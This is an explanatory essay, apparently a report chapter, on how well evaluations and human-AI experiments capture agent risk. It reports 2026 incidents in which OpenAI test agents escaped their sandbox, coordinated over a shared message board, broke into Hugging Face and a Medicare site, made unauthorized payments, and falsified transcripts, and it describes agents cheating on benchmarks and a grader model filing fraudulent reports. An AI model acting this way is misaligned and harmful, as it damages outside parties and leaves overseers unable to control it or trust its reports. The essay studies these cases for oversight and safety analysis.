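A benchmark measures what an agent can do when asked to do its best, but loss of control depends on what it does when it has an opportunity that nobody intended to give it. The cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol is a small sample of such behavior. METR discovered it by reading through attempts, and it would not have been visible from a time horizon alone. An agent that could tell a test from real use might also behave well only in the test, so a good score would be weakest as evidence about the systems that risk researchers worry about most.

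Evaluators also have to choose the tasks in advance. METR can add longer tasks, and Epoch can add its own office work, but neither can sample the uses people will invent after a model's release. Scores can show that a model is general enough that its designers can't keep track of its uses, but not what those uses will be.

A score also cannot be used to determine how much supervision people should give up. Narayanan objects to a world run by AI companies without people, and Shneiderman demands that someone remain responsible. Both positions would still hold if every agent in that world were perfectly reliable.

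Hanna and Luis could agree on every figure and still disagree about what their hospital should do. Hanna would want a doctor to approve every order, because agents failed at more than half of OpenAI's two- to four-hour tasks in October. Luis would point out that the success rate had doubled in seven months, and would prepare for the agents the hospital will be using in 2029, when their three years are up. Measuring October's agents more precisely would not settle this, because Hanna and Luis disagree about how capable agents will be in 2029.

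## Experiments on people working with AI

Hanna wants a doctor to approve every order because she expects the doctor and the software together to make fewer mistakes than either would alone. Human-centered AI researchers make the same prediction about well-designed tools in general, and Shneiderman gives it as one reason for combining high control with high automation. Experimenters can test this prediction by giving the same task to people working alone, to an AI system alone, and to people using the system.

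### The 2024 meta-analysis

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared groups using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If test scores usually vary by about 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means the averages differ by 5 points.

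On average across the experiments, people using AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person to a better AI made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). On decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options, combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27), while on creative work such as writing they seemed to do better (*g* = 0.19). The gain on creative work came from only 34 measurements and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task probably is not.

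Much research in human-centered AI concerns how a system should explain its suggestions or show how confident it is. In these experiments, neither made a significant difference.

### How a weaker partner lowers accuracy

One team in the meta-analysis used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. Participants saw the AI's answer and then gave their own:

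| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI judged 73 out of 100 hotel reviews correctly. People corrected some of its mistakes but overruled more of its correct judgments, so the total fell to 69. In a similar task with birds, people's changes increased the number of correct answers by 17. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

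Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *d* the share of its wrong answers that a person corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Then:

combined accuracy = *a* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*) × *d*

A person who checks an AI's answers improves accuracy only if *d*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of answers the AI gets right, *d* is the chance that the person corrects a wrong answer, and *s* is the chance that the person spoils a right one. The person must be more than 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one if the AI is right 73 percent of the time, and more than 99 times as likely if it is right 99 percent of the time.

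Suppose a doctor corrects 60 percent of wrong doses and spoils 10 percent of right ones:

| AI alone | Right doses spoiled, per 100 orders | Wrong doses corrected, per 100 orders | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 7.3 | 16.2 | 81.9% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 6.0 | 87.0% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 3.0 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.6 | 89.7% |

The same doctor raises the weakest system's accuracy by almost 9 points and lowers the strongest's by more than 9. She no longer improves accuracy once the AI is right about 86 percent of the time. In practice, she would probably overrule a more reliable system less often. She would then change fewer correct doses to wrong ones, but automation bias would also lead her to miss more of the AI's errors. If she approved everything, the combined accuracy would equal the AI's.

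The formula counts every mistake equally, as most of these experiments do. A doctor who makes ten harmless doses slightly worse but stops one lethal dose lowers the accuracy score, even though her patients are better off.

### Whether newer AI changes the result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images. The experiments came from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is lower than in 2024, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and leaving out unusual experiments raises the figure to −0.20. On average, then, better AI has not produced the advantage from combining people and AI that human-centered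 AI researchers predict.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. The others can show whether a tool helps its users, but not whether the users do better than the tool would alone. A hospital that must have a doctor sign every prescription may need only the comparison with doctors alone. The estimated gain over people alone may also be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains.

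AI agents did most of the new analysis. GPT-6 Astra read the papers and extracted the numbers, and Claude Fable 5.1, a model from another company, checked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 83 percent of the decisions about which papers to include and found no wrong numbers. The researchers checked small samples themselves. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models much less capable than the best ones of October 2026.

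Two results differ from those of 2024. People gained more from AI that explained its answers, and people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. Both results are tentative because the researchers tested many such patterns. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways.

In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Shneiderman's phone camera divides the work between software and user, but only three of the analysis's 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance. The averages therefore count strongly against having a person approve or reject finished answers, as Hanna plans, but they are a much weaker test of the human-centered designs that Shneiderman recommends.

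### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Software developers have used AI agents more than people in most other professions. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

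The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent. Afterward they thought it had cut their time by 20 percent, but they had actually taken 19 percent longer with AI than without it.

The trial shows that experienced users can be wrong about whether a tool helps them. This is a problem for any design that leaves users to decide when to rely on AI, and for companies that choose tools by asking employees whether they like them. The trial did not measure what the AI could do alone, so it cannot show whether the developers improved its work.

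METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. The ten developers who returned were now about 18 percent faster with AI, while the 47 new participants were about 4 percent faster, a difference that could be due to chance. But METR (2026) considers the data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. If she enters all ten in the trial, the measured saving is 25 percent. If she leaves out the five that AI would speed up, because she doesn't want to risk having to do them without AI, the measured saving is zero.

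*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers may therefore have some sense of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much. According to *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (Birchtree, 2026), METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase.

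When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The first trial is a reason not to take such reports at face value. The slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to current tools, but no sound experiment has yet measured how current tools affect experienced developers.

### An AI system against physicians

In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft. It has a language model play a panel of doctors who decide what to ask a patient, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier report on the project, describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A separate language model reveals details of each case only when the system or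 a physician asks for them.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference works | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very difficult cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals usually give cases this hard to specialists or teams. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, and that Microsoft's way of organizing them added to it. If so, such systems could improve in hospitals with every new model, without anyone redesigning them for doctors.

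Microsoft compared the system with physicians but reported no results for physicians using it. The study therefore cannot show whether a doctor would catch the system's errors, which occurred in 17 percent of the difficult cases, or would reject its correct diagnoses. To match the system's 83 percent accuracy, a doctor using it would have to be almost five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to reject a right one. That may be hard for someone who solves about a third of such cases alone, though recognizing a bad diagnosis can be easier than finding a good one.

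Microsoft's next study, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will involve real patients, but the plan is again to compare the system's assessments with those that physicians make independently. A hospital deciding between Hanna's plan and Luis's would learn more from a third group of physicians who see the system's diagnosis before giving their own.

Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used actual cases from the same hospital's emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that researchers graded diagnoses by an OpenAI reasoning model at three points between a patient's arrival and admission. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the model was 67.1 percent accurate, compared with 50.0 to 55.3 percent for physicians. The model's lead was largest early on, when the least information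 was available. The model worked only from text, whereas a doctor can also see that a patient is pale or in pain.

These two studies suggest that AI now outperforms people at diagnosis from written records. In the 2024 meta-analysis, adding a person made the results worse on tasks where AI outperformed people.

### Coding agents and their missing users

A group that includes researchers from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Princeton thinks the field is measuring the wrong thing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argued in August that research on coding agents concentrates on how much an agent can do alone and leaves out the person it works for. They expect the next large gains to come from how agents and people work together, and propose measuring four qualities:

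- *Task alignment:* how closely the agent's understanding of a request matches what the user meant.
- *Steerability:* whether the agent pauses at the choices that matter and then does what the user asks.
- *Verification:* how often the user's judgment of the result agrees with whether it is actually correct.
- *Adaptability:* how much the agent improves through experience with a user and a project.

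Steerability is a way to measure something that Shneiderman's single axis of human control leaves vague. An experimenter lets a user intervene at some point in a task and compares what the agent does next with what it should have done. An agent that asks for approval at 50 trivial steps but not before deleting a file would do badly because it pauses in the wrong places.

Checking an agent's work takes effort, and agents often make it harder than necessary. Wang and colleagues found that agents' changes to software are consistently longer than the ideal ones, even when the changes work. Agents also write many of the tests for their own code, so those tests are not independent evidence, and the user has to check them too. The paper suggests that agents should instead present evidence suited to the task and the user, such as a preview of a web page or a short note on how a data analysis handled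 missing values.

In response to the objection that AI will soon write all code and make this research pointless, the paper argues that people will still have to specify what they want and judge what they get. It adds that many of these decisions depend on personal taste or on facts that only one person knows. For example, an investor who tells an agent to "be more conservative" means one thing if she is retired and another if she has just left college. Even a far better agent would have to find out which she meant, though it might need to ask only one question.

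Others object that model developers should work on capabilities first and leave users' needs to product designers. The paper's counterexample is ChatGPT, which was much more useful than GPT-3 because OpenAI included people's preferences in its training, which product designers could not have added later.

Risk researchers can reply that they already study part of this problem through scalable oversight, which includes using AI to help people supervise more capable systems. The two research programs overlap a good deal, since both are meant to help people use their limited attention more effectively. They differ in their assumptions about the agent and the person checking it.

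The proposed measure of verification compares the user's judgment with the correct answer, so somebody has to know that answer. It can also give a high score to a user who checks nothing. If an agent gets 99 of 100 changes right and the user approves them all without looking, her judgment is correct 99 percent of the time, although she missed the only mistake. The measure would rise as agents improved, even if people were losing the ability to supervise them. Reporting *d*, the share of wrong results that users catch, would avoid this problem.

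The paper also relies on agents to choose the evidence people see. Owen and Bye's agents wrote summaries that left out or played down the repeated training runs behind their inflated scores. A person who read only those summaries would have approved the results. Evidence that an agent selects about its own work is least useful when the agent has something to gain from approval, and this is the case risk researchers plan for.

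The paper's questions still matter with scalable oversight. If a second AI warns that an agent is about to do something dangerous, someone has to read the warning, understand it and act in time. One of the questions is how much explanation people can take in before their judgment gets worse, and Luis needs an answer as much as Hanna does.

### Control, context and superintelligence

In all these experiments, the AI gave advice or did what people asked, and they were free to ignore it. It had no reason to prevent them from overruling it. The results therefore show how much performance suffers when people make the final decision, but not whether people could keep that power. The loss in performance still matters for control. If a doctor's approval makes a hospital's results worse, the hospital has a reason to stop asking for it, as Gwern predicted of companies that use tools. Nielsen's manager,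 who chooses among proposals from an AI with better judgment than hers, is in the same position as the participants who changed correct judgments of hotel reviews to wrong ones.

The experiments give more support to the human-centered view that designers need to know the context of use. In two tasks where the AI was equally accurate and had the same interface, people working with it identified birds better than either did alone, but were worse than the AI alone at spotting fake reviews. Testing only on birds would have led to the wrong conclusion about reviews. No single trial can therefore establish whether people should supervise a general-purpose system, and someone has to repeat the trial for each important use. METR's second trial suggests that even this may not be enough, because within a year developers had changed how they work so much that many would no longer join the group without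 AI.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the diagnostic result a step toward "medical superintelligence", according to Сизов. Outperforming generalists who work alone on written cases is far from superintelligence. The formula for combined accuracy implies that people would have to be extremely selective about overruling a superintelligent AI to avoid making its results worse. The formula cannot predict *d*, because a more capable system may make mistakes that are harder to notice, and it does not account for a system that tries to hide its mistakes.

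A longer trial would help answer some questions, such as whether doctors lose skills after years of relying on AI, but it would still need an answer key. Hanna can measure how many errors doctors catch because she knows which doses she planted. If no person can judge a system's work, she could still plant mistakes that people understand, but the share they catch may be a poor guide to how many of the system's own mistakes they would find.

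## Agents in use: how much they are left to do and what has gone wrong

In the experiments, researchers chose the tasks and usually knew the right answers. Everyday use has no set of right answers to check agents against, so the evidence comes from companies' usage records and reports of incidents. The best usage records cover programmers, who step in often. Most of the incidents reported in 2026 happened in OpenAI's research, where agents ran with hardly anyone watching.

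### How long agents run before someone steps in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and on a random sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers run on the company's models.

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January that cutoff had passed 45 minutes, though it later fell somewhat. If 999 turns lasted 45 seconds each and one lasted 45 minutes, the long one would take up about 6 percent of the agent's working time.

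The cutoff rose steadily instead of jumping with each new Anthropic model. The company infers that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work, and that its models could do more unattended than people let them.

Claude Code normally asks for approval before each action, but users can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent among users with 750. The experienced users also interrupted Claude in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving every step to watching for problems, which is close to what Shneiderman wants from a control center. They may also have been doing harder work that needed more correction.

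Approvals are weak evidence of supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people stop checking what they approve, as does Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Someone who clicks through 50 requests without reading them may have less control than someone who turns the requests off and watches the agent.

Most of these users seem to work alongside the agent rather than hand over whole jobs. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent also stopped by itself, most often to let the user choose between approaches. In a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, users spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. They could spend those hours steering the agent or waiting for it,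 so the figure does not show how much they delegate.

The sample of individual actions covers more kinds of work. A person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of the actions. About 8,000 actions, or 0.8 percent, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87 percent of actions in the simplest work but only 67 percent in the most complex, where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

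Nearly half of the actions were software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A designer can therefore study programmers as the main users, but the rest of the work is spread across many contexts. Anthropic often can't identify those contexts even afterward, because it sees single actions rather than whole jobs. It can't tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test. The customer usually knows, which is another reason for human-centered researchers to work with the organizations that adopt agents.

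Anthropic sells these agents and benefits from evidence that people remain in charge of them. For privacy reasons, its staff could not read the underlying records. Claude classified them instead and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73 percent is an upper bound. The number of Claude Code users also doubled between January and mid-February, so a change in the averages may reflect new users rather than new habits. Anthropic acknowledges most of these limits. Programming is also easier to check than most other work. These findings are not evidence of how agents behave in an AI company's own tests, where there may be no user to interrupt them.

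### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The company did not know whose system it was. Four days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and it said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's test of how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, but the agents found weaknesses in a service they shared, used it to leave messages for one another, and reached the internet.

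Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, examined what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They had usually begun looking for ways to cheat after receiving an impossible task. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

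The agents soon worked out the answers that would have earned them a passing score, but they wrote to one another that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring program did not check how they had obtained the answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

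Some agents refused to take part. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Others noted that the attack was probably unauthorized but carried on. One agent paused over this, then continued when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They obtained passwords, other credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and notified law enforcement. In the following days, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.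 OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused the shared service to fail. Security staff repaired it, which happened to erase the messages. The people in charge did not know what the messages meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

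Few AI incidents have had so much outside scrutiny, but the investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. Because the transcripts were so numerous and long, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, which METR calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but METR says the report discloses any other removal important to its conclusions. People who supervise agents depend on transcripts to find out what happened, but the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of those METR evaluated, in an attempt to mislead the scoring program.

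### The Medicare portal and later disclosures

In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Tom Williams reconstructed the events from government emails in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent retrieved public and non-public files from the Medicare site. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

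OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after reviewing past agent runs. On September 10, 83 days after the breach, it emailed a government address for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the delay, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. The government set up a taskforce and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

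Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government was using the agent that broke into its systems. Human-centered methods start from the context of use, and in both cases the people harmed were outside it. A designer who had interviewed the agents' users and watched them work would have met only OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI now publishes a list of such cases. The list had 19 by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, though OpenAI had found or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In the latest case, from October 6, a model that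 OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

Grading may also help explain why agents cheat. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and did not consistently flag its behavior. Forlini quotes Bengio's argument that a scoring program that misses successful cheating rewards it and makes similar cheating more likely.

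Outsiders found some of the incidents first. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had written about it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Other researchers then traced agents to a dozen more websites. Fortune (2026) reported that, at Vanderbilt University, agents had requested a single news page tens of thousands of times and left one user's access key in a public log.

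Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had considered the wiki episode similar to cases it had already described, and that the field has no clear standard for reporting such behavior. Later in September, OpenAI published its own voluntary rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. European rules would not have supplied the missing standard. They require a serious security breach to be reported within five days, and serious harm to people, property or the environment within 15 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki fit neither category, and that such reports go to regulators rather than the public.

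### Warning shot, normal accident or managed prompts

AI risk researchers saw the July attack as an early form of the failures they had predicted. Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit concerned with superintelligence, called it "GPT's first felony". In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he argues that the agents grabbed a useful resource, internet access, and that later systems might grab computing power or recruit people to help them escape. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR report's investigators calls the attack a major "warning shot" and adds that it may be the last one. OpenAI also uses that phrase. Anthropic and Meta reported afterward that their models had also broken into real systems during tests.

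The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) offers a calmer interpretation. The term "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that some complex systems will have accidents even under flawless management. The essay compares the July attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that spread out of control and disabled some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. Volunteers who happened to know one another contained it. The government then set up an emergency response team with four part-time workers, but similar teams took more than 15 years to form a working international network. The essay calls for building such institutions for AI agents much faster and opposes banning whole categories of experiments.

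The missed signals in May and early July fit this account well, as does the headline of IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). The essay says Hugging Face waited weeks for the truth to emerge, but OpenAI took responsibility five days after Hugging Face's announcement. The Australian government's 83 days would have been a better example of a long delay.

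Perrow himself concluded that if accidents are unavoidable, society might have to redesign or give up some technologies. The essay acknowledges this, but replies that people may decide the accidents are a smaller burden than the redesign, and that each accident teaches them how to prevent others. This reasoning works for accidents that society can recover from. A risk researcher could agree that what happened in July was a normal accident and still object to a policy of accepting accidents, because the one they fear most would leave nobody to learn from it.

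In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to how people describe the attack, such as a podcast's reference to "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. He explains that an agent is a fairly simple program running in a loop. It prompts a language model for the next step, carries out the answer and adds the result to its next prompt. Because the model handles long prompts badly, the program may start a second loop with a fresh, shorter prompt for part of the job. Newport therefore describes what people call a swarm as a way of managing prompts.

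Readers objected that the July agents were not parts of one job. OpenAI had started them separately on different tasks, and they organized themselves. Newport agreed in a September 1 correction that there had been many hundreds of independent loops. He noted that the model was reportedly trained to cooperate, which makes the messages less surprising. OpenAI likewise thinks the behavior began with training in which agents were supposed to work together.

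Newport's doubts about the agents' written reasoning are stronger. Studies have found that a model's stated reasons sometimes have little to do with how it reached its answer, and a model trained on many stories about rebellious machines may imitate them. The agents' messages, such as "We should not" or excited talk of a swarm, are therefore poor evidence of a conscience or a conspiracy. But the break-in happened whatever the agents wrote, because even without any inner life, seven hundred programs ran unauthorized code on another company's servers.

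Newport considers the attack harmful and wants AI companies to stop running such loops unsupervised with powerful tools. He also wants strict liability for the damage the loops cause. For security work he recommends a system that a person directs in conversation, which Shneiderman would call a supertool. He rejects the risk researchers' account but wants a stricter limit on agents than the normal-accident essay recommends.

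### Observations that would separate the readings

If ordinary engineering is enough, ordinary safeguards should stop the behavior. OpenAI tested this after the attack by giving a model the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT. With these in place, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure in the same kind of test could fall by a factor of more than 100.

This is good evidence that safeguards matter, but a hundredfold reduction may be too little when a company runs agents in large numbers. OpenAI gives the ratio without the underlying rates, so suppose that one agent in 100 would break in without the safeguards and one in 10,000 with them. If the company starts 30,000 agents that behave independently, the chance that at least one breaks in is

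1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 95%

In July, the message board that the attackers used began with one agent, and other agents joined after finding it. So preventing a repeat also depends on monitors catching the first agent before it can share what it found.

Testing successive models on the same tasks with the same safeguards would give better evidence. On the normal-accident reading, incidents will become rarer as companies fix each weakness. Many risk researchers expect more capable agents to find new weaknesses faster than people can fix the old ones. The METR and Redwood researchers lean toward this second view. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

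An experiment could also test Newport's doubts about written reasoning. One of his readers suggested that the agents might not have done much of what they did if they had not "believed" the scoring program would check their methods. Researchers could tell half of a new group of agents, truthfully, that the program checks only the answer. If those agents stop once they have the answer and the others still attack, then the written reasoning about scoring reflected something that drives their behavior. If both halves attack equally often, it becomes more plausible that the model was inventing reasons afterward, as Newport suspects.

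Risk researchers also predict that agents will try to avoid being shut down. The events of July provide little evidence of this. OpenAI began stopping the runs on July 19, after an alert led it to investigate, and it locked away the model most responsible. People had lost track of the agents for days but could still stop them. This was not yet a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because their definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A system that hid its activity or copied itself elsewhere when it learned of a planned shutdown would be much stronger evidence for the risk researchers' view.

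### How often incidents happen, and what better agents would do

Nobody can calculate the rate of such incidents from the published reports. OpenAI told the Australian government that its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but dividing 19 cases by that number would be meaningless, because a single case can involve hundreds of agents, a review includes only what its monitors detect, and OpenAI decides what to publish.

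Differences in the number of incidents reported for each company mostly reflect how much each company discloses. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents. Of these, 21 come from system cards, the safety reports Anthropic publishes with new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. This does not mean that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, and a company that publishes nothing would appear to have no incidents.

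Independent searches would help estimate how many incidents have been missed. Suppose a company finds 20 incidents, outside researchers find ten, and five are on both lists. The company has found half of the outsiders' cases. If it has also found half of all cases, there were about 40 in total, 15 of which nobody has discovered. The true number would be higher if both searches tend to catch the same conspicuous cases. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had already found that official reporting processes were underdeveloped, and noted that the European Union had not yet explained how companies should analyze root causes.

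Past incidents are also an uncertain guide to how more capable agents will behave. The agents in July were working on extremely difficult tasks with reduced safeguards, and an expert quoted by Scimex warns that a system may behave very differently with other tools, access, time or safeguards. A better agent might solve a hard task honestly and have no reason to cheat. It might also recognize that a task is impossible and say so, which OpenAI is now training its models to do. Or it might cheat and leave less evidence than 70,000 messages. If companies report fewer incidents next year, readers will not be able to tell from that number alone whether agents have become safer or their misbehavior has become harder to detect.
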